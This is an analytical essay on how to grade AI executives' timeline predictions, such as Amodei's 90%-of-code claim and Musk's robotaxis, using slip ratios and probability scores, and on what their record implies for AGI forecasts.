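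Tetlock's experts were filling in a survey and did not risk public embarrassment if they were wrong. Company leaders have investors and customers listening, which gives them more reason to reinterpret a failed prediction. Their predictions are also much more loosely worded, which makes them easier to reinterpret.

### Amodei's shrinking claim

Amodei's six-month deadline for AI to write 90% of code passed in September 2025. That month he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He added that people thought his prediction had been falsified "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". Ryan Greenblatt, who collected these statements for Redwood Research, objects that 70% is very different from 90%. At 70%, people still write three times as much of the code as they would at 90%.

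Amodei had a point about the engineers, because his original answer had not predicted mass layoffs and their absence didn't show it was wrong. But Greenblatt was measuring how much code AI wrote, and he estimated that it was only about half of what Anthropic merged.

In October, Marc Benioff interviewed Amodei at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Amodei said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true". Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei answered, "not uniformly". He had narrowed his March claim about "the code" first to code at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and then to code on many teams at Anthropic. Greenblatt thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90%, but a minority can still be "many", so the narrower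 claim may well have been true.

Few readers will have seen the qualification. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) reported the larger claim a few days later. Greenblatt doesn't blame the journalists, because Amodei never clearly took back "absolutely true". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* also reports Amodei saying that teams were roughly ten times as productive. That is well above even the fourfold gain the median respondent reported when Anthropic polled its research staff the following March.

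Narrowing the claim to Anthropic made a great difference, because many software companies were still reporting significantly lower shares in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the prediction, it began its answer with "Grade: F". It put AI's share at about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the chatbot judged the prediction as most listeners would have understood it.

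Amodei could reasonably have argued what Tetlock calls "it almost happened", at least about his own company. Instead, he said that what he predicted had happened, and he was still saying so to Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026.

### Hinton and the direction of travel

In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly about radiologists in 2016. He said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, fairly reported this as an admission of a mistake.

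The part about images is less convincing, because it fits his prediction about deep learning but not his advice to stop training radiologists, who do much more than read images.

Saying that a forecast was "wrong on timing but not direction" is the defense Tetlock calls "just off on timing", and nothing can refute it unless the forecaster gives a new date. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs similarly said that his questions covered too short a period and that long-term trends would prove them right. But they held opposing ideologies, as Collins points out, so only a few of them could be right about those trends.

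Hinton's defence that he was right about the direction would also excuse the forecasters who badly underestimated AI's progress on the MATH benchmark, since they were right about the direction too.

### Tesla's new words

Tesla sold "Full Self-Driving" for years before adding "(Supervised)" to the name. The new name is more accurate, but it also makes an old promise easier to forget, because a buyer who sees it today has no reason to suspect that Tesla once expected the same package to drive unsupervised.

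The promised area has also shrunk, from the whole country to Tesla's Robotaxi zones. This would be a reasonable first step if Tesla presented it as a smaller goal than the original. But Musk still promises unsupervised driving everywhere in 2027, so he at least has not accepted the smaller goal.

Musk can also claim that the conditions were not met, because he made his July 2025 prediction about robotaxis for half the population subject to regulatory approval. That condition doesn't excuse the miss, since regulators weren't what held Tesla back in Texas.

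### Altman: "I was wrong about a few things"

Altman made his admission in an interview with the podcaster David Senra, released on 23 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). Senra had asked about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, head of the shopping-software company Shopify, that every business would be up for grabs in 2026. Altman doubted it. He had expected AI to disrupt the economy soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and it hadn't, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

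Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* quotes Altman as saying, "I think I was wrong about a few things." He said the economy had "so much inertia", with people buying from the same companies and wanting to use their tools in the same way, and this meant that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". As an example, he said he has OpenAI's agent Codex but still goes through his inbox by hand.

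Altman's statement is more candid than anything Amodei said about his coding prediction, but also vaguer. The Next Web notes that Altman didn't say how far off the timelines were or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thought wrong. The obvious candidate is his January 2025 statement that agents might materially change companies' output that year. By saying "we've all been," he also spread the blame to people who had predicted slow adoption from the start.

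Inertia is a convenient explanation for a company that sells AI, because it implies that the technology was ready and customers were slow to adopt it. It doesn't explain why OpenAI's 2025 agents were unreliable. Gizmodo calls Altman's admission a camouflaged sales pitch, which seems a little harsh, since he also said that AI had not yet had its "iPhone moment" and called this "mostly a product failure". OpenAI makes the products, so he was accepting some of the responsibility.

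A month later, when Altman recalled OpenAI's forecast of an AI research intern, he left out his own earlier doubts. The experts Tetlock studied similarly tended to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

That August, according to The Next Web, Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their promises. He was talking about benefits such as curing cancer and didn't mention the coding prediction.

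### Clarifying or moving the target

People do misread predictions, so a speaker who explains one afterwards isn't necessarily cheating. A grader can check the record to see whether the original words included the narrower meaning and whether the speaker stated it before the outcome was known. The grader can also ask whether the speaker would have accepted a miss on the narrower meaning. This usually takes some guesswork, but Amodei's case provides direct evidence. He still called his prediction true even though AI hadn't written 90% of Anthropic's merged code either.

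| Later explanation | In the original words? | Stated before the outcome? | Would a miss have counted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% of code didn't mean 90% of engineers losing their jobs | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Fair clarification |
| Amodei: he meant Anthropic and some other companies | Only hinted at | No | Apparently not | Moved the target |
| Amodei: many teams | No | No | Unclear | Moved the target |
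| Hinton: he meant image analysis | For the prediction, but not for the advice | No | Yes, since he concedes the timing | Partly fair |
| Musk: subject to regulatory approval | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Fair condition, but not the cause of the miss |
| Tesla: only inside Robotaxi zones | No | No | Unclear | A new and smaller claim |

A speaker who fails this test may still be sincere. Tetlock's experts mostly seem to have believed their own excuses, and Greenblatt suspects that Amodei had only a vague sense of how much code AI was writing and described it in a flattering way.

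Graders, like Amodei, can change a claim after its deadline. In the forum post *Dario Amodei*, a user marked the coding prediction "False in the relevant sense" and ruled out the number of lines as a measure. Another user replied that lines were a fairly natural measure of the amount of code, and probably what Amodei had meant. The first user had a sensible reason, since a simple script can produce any number of lines. But Amodei never excluded lines, so excluding them after the deadline changes his claim. The stricter rule was also unnecessary, because the prediction failed on a count of merged lines anyway.

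### Is denying a miss worse than a bold forecast?

Greenblatt takes Amodei's missed coding prediction as some evidence that Amodei's forecasts are too aggressive. He is more concerned that Amodei wouldn't admit the miss, because Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate the pace of AI, while part of its plan for preventing catastrophes depends on people trusting what it says about how capable and dangerous its systems are. He therefore gives little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks, even on simple matters of fact, but he does believe precise claims in the technical reports Anthropic publishes with its models.

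Listeners can discount the forecasts of someone who is always too optimistic, as many people do with Musk, but only if they know how earlier forecasts turned out. A bold forecast that turns out wrong misleads people until its date arrives, and a forecaster who then denies the miss also misleads them about how much to trust the next one.

Greenblatt also worried that his post might discourage executives from making specific predictions. A leader who says only that AI will change everything can't be proven wrong. He praised Amodei for making the prediction at all, and asked for more forecasts covering the next three to twelve months, with clear rules for judging whether they came true and better measures than the share of code written by AI. He suggested predicting which programming tasks AI would be able to do alone, or how much it would speed up Anthropic's engineers.

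The criticism doesn't seem to have discouraged Amodei from making predictions. His January 2026 prediction about AI taking over software engineering from start to finish was much bolder. Anthropic has since published a figure for Claude's share of merged code, much as Greenblatt had asked. Other executives may have become more cautious, but that would be hard to detect because nobody can count the predictions they decided not to make.

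## How should a prediction that comes true late be scored?

A prediction that comes true late is still a miss, but a grader should record how late it was. Hit-or-miss scoring gives the same mark to a prediction that comes true three months late and one that never comes true. It also rewards forecasters for choosing distant deadlines.

Predictions often come true late. The State of AI Report attributes its own misses more to getting the timing wrong than to getting the direction wrong. In 2018, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

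### The slip ratio

The *slip ratio* is the time from the prediction to the event, divided by the time predicted. An event that takes twice as long as predicted has a ratio of 2. If the event hasn't happened yet, the time so far divided by the time predicted gives a minimum ratio, which rises every month.

Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months, a midpoint of 4.5 months. In May 2026, almost 15 months later, Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic was more than 80%. If it reached 90% only after that, the slip ratio is above 3. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a stock-market prospectus quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). If "contributions" means roughly the same as merged code, the ratio is at most about 4, and the prediction came true at Anthropic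 up to a year after his six-month deadline.

| Prediction | Made | Months predicted | Months taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: AI ranks first in competitive programming | February 2025 | 11 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Brin: self-driving rides for the public, with a supervisor | September 2012 | 60 | 55 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI: research intern, by its own definition | October 2025 | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Amodei: 90% on SWE-bench | November 2024 | 12 | 17 | 1.4 |
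| Brin: the same rides, without a supervisor | September 2012 | 60 | 97 | 1.6 |
| Apple: a more personal Siri | June 2024 | 12 | 27 | 2.3 |
| Amodei: 90% of code at Anthropic | March 2025 | 4.5 | 15 to 18 | About 3 to 4 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | 21 | 32 so far | At least 1.5 |
| Altman: agents materially change companies' output | January 2025 | 12 | 23 so far | At least 1.9 |
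| Hinton: AI better than radiologists | Late 2016 | 60 | About 120 so far | At least 2 |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | April 2019 | 20 | 91 so far | At least 4.5 |
| Amodei: 90% of code everywhere | March 2025 | 4.5 | 21 so far | At least 4.6 |
| Musk: complete autonomy | December 2015 | 24 | 132 so far | At least 5.5 |

These ratios are not fully comparable. Amodei's use the midpoint of his range, while most of the others use a deadline, which makes a forecast look more accurate because people usually expect an event before its deadline. Amodei's ratio for Anthropic would be 2.5 to 3 if measured against his six-month deadline. Averaging the column would also be misleading, because the "at least" figures are still growing.

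A high ratio doesn't always mean a long delay. Fully driverless rides came about three years after Brin's deadline, and Anthropic reached 90% within about a year of Amodei's, yet Amodei's ratio is about twice as high. The ratio is more useful for judging how much a speaker underestimates timelines, but someone who was waiting for the product would get more use from the delay in months.

### A score for dates

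The slip ratio uses a single date, so it ignores how sure the forecaster was. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) takes the forecaster's probabilities for all possible dates into account. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, define it as

CRPS = ∫ (*H*(*s*) − *F*(*s*))² d*s*

Here *F*(*s*) is the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by time *s*, and *H*(*s*) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The grader works out the Brier score at every moment for the forecast that the event has happened by then, and adds up the scores over time. If time is measured in months, the total is also in months, and lower is better. For a forecaster who names one date with complete certainty, the total is the number of months by which that date was wrong.

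Suppose an optimist spreads the probability of an event evenly over months 3 to 6, and the event happens at month 15. The score is zero until month 3. Between months 3 and 6, the optimist's probability that the event has already happened climbs from 0 to 100%, and the squared gaps add up to one month. For the next nine months the optimist is wrongly certain that it has happened, which adds nine months, for a total of 10.

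A forecaster who spread the probability over months 6 to 30 would do much better, scoring 2.4 months, with 0.4 from before the event and 2.0 from after it. A sceptic who spread it over months 120 to 240 would score 145 months, with 105 from the period when the sceptic was certain that the event had not happened and 40 from the period when the probability was climbing.

The extreme sceptic therefore scores far worse than the early optimist, even though the optimist missed a deadline and the sceptic's had not arrived. This is partly because a forecast for an event at month 15 can be at most 15 months too early but any number of months too late. A sceptic who named month 40 would be off by 25 months and an optimist who named month 4.5 by only 10.5, so the optimist scores better under CRPS. The sceptic would score better if errors were measured as ratios, since 40 is about 2.7 times 15, while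 15 is about 3.3 times 4.5.

Which forecaster scores better also depends on how hard the task turns out to be. If the event had come at month 200, the optimist would have scored 195 months and the sceptic about 13. Self-driving that works everywhere looks more like this case, and code at Anthropic looks more like the first one.

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that CRPS treats an error of a given size the same in either direction. The score also depends on how the grader interprets the forecaster's words. Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research, based on Amodei's range of three to six months, was a 65% chance within six months rather than 100%. If the other 35% were spread evenly over months 6 to 24, the optimist's score for an event at month 15 would fall from 10 months to about 5.4.

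### Events that have not happened yet

Leaving out pending events until they happen favours people who predict dates that are too early. Taggart, Loveday and Louis showed this with a simulation of 10,000 products that each fail at some point. Two forecasters had the best information, but one used it correctly and the other consistently expected failures too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the one who predicted too early had the better average score, 0.24 months against 0.32, because the products that would last longer were left out.

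A tracker would also make optimists look better than they are if it scored predictions about AI winning contests but left out the prediction of a million robotaxis as "still open". Optimists are most likely to get the date right for events that happen soon.

A better method is to add up the squared gaps only up to a cut-off. If a grader treats Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis as a firm prediction for month 20, his score at month 91 is 71 months and rising, while someone who had named 2030 would have a score of zero so far.

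The cut-off has to apply to events that have already happened as well as to pending ones. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a score that stops at the cut-off for pending events but counts the whole error for those that have happened. The paper described this score as *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they really believe. Taggart and colleagues list it as not proper, and in their simulation it too ranked the forecaster with the early dates above the accurate one. When they used the same cut-off for every product, the accurate forecaster came first.

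In the example of the event at month 15, the choice of cut-off changes the ranking.

| Probability spread over | Score at month 12 | Score at month 20 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 3 to 6 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Months 6 to 30 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Months 120 to 240 | 0 | 5 | 145 |

The sceptic has a perfect score at month 12 and still beats the optimist at month 20, five months after the event. A grader who stops at month 20 has tested only the first 20 months of each forecast. That may be enough for a reader who has to make a decision in that time, but it provides very little information about a forecast for ten years away.

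CRPS also works for quantities other than dates. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* used it to grade forecasts on Metaculus's AI questions with numerical answers. The users' combined forecast scored 0.096 on the scale used there, compared with 0.172 for a simple baseline.

### When does the right direction earn credit?

A forecaster deserves credit for predicting the direction of a change only if informed people disagreed about it beforehand. Apparently no one challenged Hinton on stage when he made his forecast about radiologists. If the other researchers there all expected software to improve at reading scans, he earns little credit for expecting it too. His advice to stop training radiologists was more distinctive, and it has held up much worse.

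One way to measure this credit is in bits. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome twice the probability a rival did gains one bit over that rival, and each further doubling adds another. Yudkowsky's 16% on olympiad gold gained him one bit over Christiano's 8% and about three over the forecasters who said 2%. But a forecaster who said 97% when everyone else said 95% would gain only 0.03 bits by being right.

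Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes scores based on the same kind of logarithm. Its Peer score compares each forecaster with the others on the same question, so a forecaster who agrees with everyone else scores zero, even when everyone is right.

Amodei deserves less credit than it might seem for getting the direction of his coding prediction right. Kevin Scott of Microsoft made a similar forecast around the same time, but with a five-year deadline. They disagreed about the date, so the date should separate their scores. Both deserve credit compared with someone who thought AI would never write most professional code.

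### Does direction or timing matter more?

The best argument for giving more weight to direction is that the predicted change still comes, even if it is late. In the three months to September 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Europa Press. Lines of code overstate productivity, but this is a very large change in how engineers work. A software company that dismissed Amodei's prediction in September 2025 because the deadline had passed would have been poorly prepared for this change a year later.

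The argument for counting timing in the score is that people act on dates. The State of AI Report argues that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", and accepts that its one-year deadlines penalize predictions that come true later.

The harm from a wrong date depends on the decision being made. Taggart and colleagues describe a simple model in which someone acts only if an event is forecast to happen before a certain date. Here a wrong forecast does harm only if the forecast date and the actual date fall on opposite sides of that cutoff, so a forecast that is off by a month can do more harm than one that is off by many years.

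A medical student choosing a specialty in 2016 might have decided that radiology was worth the training only if the work lasted until 2031, allowing five years to qualify and ten to practise. Hinton's date of 2021 was a reason to choose something else. If hospitals still need radiologists in 2031, a student who followed his advice will have given up a well-paid career because of a wrong date, and patients will have one fewer radiologist during a shortage. If hospitals stop needing them in 2029, the student will have chosen correctly even though Hinton was wrong by eight years. A forecast that is too late could lead a student to spend years training for a job that soon disappears.

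A car buyer can tolerate less error in the date. Someone who bought a Tesla with the self-driving package in October 2016 and planned to keep it for eight years could have expected, from Musk's timetable, to use unsupervised driving for about 85% of that time, but never got to use it. Musk may be right about where the technology is heading, but that doesn't help a buyer who planned to replace the car in 2024. If Musk had instead named a date that was too late, the buyer might have missed a useful feature at first, but could have bought it once it worked.

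For a legislator, how much a prediction's lateness matters depends on how long it takes to pass a law. Suppose a legislator heard Amodei's prediction in March 2025 and wanted rules for AI-written software in place before AI wrote 90% of the code at a leading company. If the law would take two years, the legislator needed to start at once, whether the change was due in 4.5 months or in 18. Amodei's error would not have affected that decision, but a sceptic's forecast of ten years would have been a reason to wait, and the law would have come too late.

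The error would do more harm if the legislator were planning support for programmers who lose their jobs. A programme launched in 2025 could have spent its budget before many people needed it, and its designers would have had to guess which workers to help. Predicted dates that are too early can also do harm after they pass, because a legislator who has prepared for several changes that didn't arrive may ignore the next warning, even if its date is right.

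## What does this record say about longer-range timelines?

The short-range record gives some reason to expect that far more capable AI will arrive later than industry leaders say, but we can't use it to estimate how much later. For OpenAI's automated researcher alone, the leaders' past errors imply dates from 2027 to 2039, depending on which earlier prediction we use for comparison.

### Four statements and their targets

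The statements come from Anthropic, OpenAI and two co-founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg.

| Speaker | Statement | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | March 2025 | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | October 2025 | March 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI within two to three years: "It's soon" | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
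| Legg | 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | November 2026 | End of 2027 |

Anthropic published its sentence on a web page summarising its recommendations to the White House. In the full submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which gives an earliest date rather than an expected one. It also predicted without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. Four days later, Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations his 70–80% chance of Nobel-level models within two to four years, which fits the submission better than the web page.

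Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system that matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses any interface a person can use for digital work, works by itself for hours, days or even weeks, and controls laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. AI may be close to meeting the first criterion in mathematics. But OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026, according to figures EconoTimes reported, so AI probably won't meet the full definition by the date on the web page.

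OpenAI's wording has also varied. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) interpreted the goal as an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. The Information reported that Pachocki described systems that can do "more advanced AI research" than an intern, which is much easier to achieve. In September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision". A supervisor might approve a plan once a month or correct the agent every hour, so unless OpenAI defines the phrase first, a grader in 2028 could judge the goal either met or missed.

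Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Legg's target is lower, since he is forecasting "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In that interview he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. His newer figure is a 65% chance before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before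 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His is the only one of the four statements with a probability, so it is the easiest to score. The 65% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and 0.42 if it doesn't.

Hassabis's definition of AGI is closer to Legg's "full AGI" than to his "minimal AGI", so their forecasts agree less than they seem to. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's estimated gap of three to six years between the two would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, one to five years later than Hassabis expects AGI.

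Other leaders think AGI already existed when Hassabis made his forecast. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

### The argument for discounting

The argument for adding years to these dates has three premises:

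- The speakers' earlier predictions came true late or not at all.
- Their new predictions are of the same kind.
- Errors in short-range predictions carry over to longer ones, and may grow with distance.

Amodei's past predictions about SWE-bench scores and code were both too early. Altman's record is mixed, since he was wrong that agents would change companies' output but too cautious about AI's discoveries in mathematics. OpenAI met its research intern goal on time, by its own definition.

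Musk has the worst record, but he made none of these four statements. His date for AI smarter than any human has moved later since 2024. Hassabis has shortened his timeline. According to a Wall Street Journal profile that Kanchwala cites, earlier in 2026 he expected AGI in three to five years, and he now expects it in two to three, though other outlets give different figures for his earlier estimate. Neither Hassabis nor Legg made any of the main short-range predictions, so their own track records give little reason to discount their dates.

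All four new predictions are about what AI will be able to do. Slow purchasing, insurance rules and habits can delay the use of AI, but they don't stop a company from building a more capable system. The missed predictions about robotaxi fleets and companies' output are therefore poor comparisons.

Long-range forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether they concern AI's capability or its use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the similar-sounding milestone of full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

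But leaders have also made large errors about broad abilities, such as driving anywhere or reading any scan, and the new targets are broad too. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI requires all four properties, so the date depends on the slowest one. If each had an independent 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all four doing so would be only 41%. The properties probably depend on some of the same advances, which would raise that figure, but a forecaster who mainly watches the fastest-moving ability will still tend to predict too early a date.

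A developer can also delay its work on purpose. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. It says it will slow or stop development again if it can't make a system safe enough. A missed date in March 2028 might therefore reflect caution more than bad forecasting.

Longer-range predictions probably miss by more months, but the error doesn't grow in proportion to the time predicted. Sergey Brin's five-year prediction of driverless rides was off by more months than Amodei's coding prediction was at Anthropic, but its slip ratio was about half as large. This is partly because even a small setback can double the wait for something due in four months.

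In one survey, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged the overall pace "just right". This suggests that longer-range forecasts aren't always too early, at least when they average the answers of many researchers with no product to sell.

### Stretching OpenAI's date

OpenAI set its March 2028 goal of an AI researcher 29 months ahead. With a slip ratio of 3, the low end of the estimate for Amodei's coding prediction at Anthropic, the goal would take 87 months and be met in January 2033. But the same plan's first goal, a research intern, had a ratio of 1, which would leave the date at March 2028.

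*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes two other comparisons. Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, scored 18 months of forecasts and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18. He also cites an estimate that AI has progressed 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. That is equivalent to a slip ratio of 1.1 to 1.4.

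| Comparison | Slip ratio | Implied date for the automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: first in competitive programming | 0.6 | Spring 2027 |
| OpenAI: research intern | 1.0 | March 2028 |
| Progress compared with *AI 2027* | 1.1 to 1.4 | June 2028 to March 2029 |
| Amodei: 90% on SWE-bench | 1.4 | March 2029 |
| Amodei: 90% of code at Anthropic | 3 to 4 | January 2033 to mid-2035 |
| Musk: complete autonomy in cars | At least 5.5 | 2039 or later |

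Even with the comparison settled, the date depends on how the timeline is stretched and from what starting point. Todd's rule could mean that leaders' goals take up to three times as long as predicted, which allows a date as late as January 2033, or that they slip by up to 12 months, which allows March 2029 at the latest. Tripling only the 18 months that remained when OpenAI reaffirmed its goal in September 2026 gives March 2031.

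The best comparisons involve similar work by similar organisations. An automated researcher would write code and run experiments inside the company that built it, much like the intern and Anthropic's coding agents, and software can measure many of the results. It doesn't need to be safe on public roads, so Musk's record on cars is the least relevant row in the table. But a researcher must also choose which questions deserve months of work, which is hard to check automatically and wasn't part of the intern's definition. A date between 2028 and 2033 is more plausible than 2039, but the table doesn't justify a narrower range.

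Using hit rates instead of delays has the same problem. Someone who relied on AI Forecast Ledger's one success in five resolved predictions would give OpenAI's goal a 20% chance. But the ledger collects famous predictions, and in September 2026 it rated three of its six open ones as on track. If those three come true and the other three fail, its hit rate will rise to 36%.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are largely disagreements about the history of technology rather than about AI itself. As an early example of trusting one trend too far, they cite the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. Comparing AI with computer chips suggests steady exponential progress,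 while comparing it with self-driving cars suggests that the last few problems will take a decade, and more data about chips or cars can't show which comparison is right.

### How have long-range forecasts done?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates were often 50 years apart, and the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. Fifteen had already failed, and these had also tended to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away.

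The paper also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the speaker was an expert, and some people appeared in both groups. After Armstrong sorted the speakers properly, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The tendency to choose that range therefore remained after the correction, though it was weaker in some groups.

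Today's leaders don't fit this pattern. A prediction for 20 years away is unlikely to embarrass anyone soon, but Legg's and OpenAI's predictions can be checked within 16 months. Published predictions may also have been a biased sample of what researchers believed. Several well-known predictions from before 1980 were much too early, but most of the computer scientists who answered a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

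Armstrong and Sotala explain some of the difficulty by distinguishing "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work and money, from insight, which is very hard to schedule. One of their examples of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians then had no good way to predict when it would happen. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Much of the progress that made this possible came from training larger models with more computing power, which is mostly grind. If enough grind can produce insight, long-range forecasts based on computing trends may be more useful than the paper suggested.

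Other researchers have scored forecasts about technology in general. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that he wanted people who had thought seriously about technology but weren't famous for being right. Asimov and Clarke were each right on a little under half of the predictions that Arb could settle, and Heinlein on about a third. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren’t great, but weren’t terrible either", and Karnofsky thought their record seemed fine.

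Scoring these predictions involved a lot of judgement. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb published a score of correct for this, then agreed to change it to ambiguous after a reader objected that autopilots aren't central control. Karnofsky's choice of writers may also have been less neutral than he hoped, because writers whose predictions soon looked ridiculous were less likely to stay famous.

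Dan Luu, a programmer, did his own review of well-known futurists and judged them much more harshly. He found most of them wrong far more often than right, and thought that reviews like Arb's gave too much credit for vague statements. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, doubted that we could learn much from such records either way. Old forecasts are often too vague to judge and rarely include probabilities. They also usually lack a simple baseline for comparison, so a 45% hit rate could be impressive if the predictions were bold or poor if they were obvious.

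Muehlhauser's doubts apply even more strongly to AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate on. Nobody can learn how late AGI predictions usually are until AGI arrives, and a forecaster with an excellent record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead may have no special skill at predicting when that will be.

### The case against a blanket discount

Many forecasts have underestimated the speed of technical progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, who gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey instead of about 30 years. The slip ratio is roughly 0.06, a far larger proportional error than in any of the leaders' late predictions.

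Todd made a similar mistake. He gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He has an obvious interest in showing that sceptics underestimated AI progress, but he had also underestimated it in forecasts he published beforehand. He correctly agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. His findings are therefore a reason not to discount claims about capabilities, but they don't justify the same trust in claims about the economy.

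Forecasters have also kept revising in the same direction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, both experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. If forecasters were making full use of what they knew, their next revision would be as likely to move the date later as earlier. A run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that they were reacting too slowly, although they may also be moving together because they read one another's forecasts.

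Discounting the leaders' forecasts can do harm if it only replaces one date with another. A planner who triples OpenAI's timeline and plans only for 2033 is treating 2028 as impossible. It would be better to lower the probability of the early date and spread the rest over later years. If preparing for an automated researcher costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 10%. A planner who started at 50% for March 2028 and halved it because of the leaders' record would still be at 25%, which is enough to justify preparing.

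Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues suggest tying some decisions to events instead of dates. Governments could adjust workforce policy when job losses appear in the data, and stop assuming slow progress if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself or automates more than half of AI research. Some measures take too long to set up for this to work. If a government needs two years to build a laboratory for testing dangerous AI systems, it would have to start before the event that shows the laboratory is needed.
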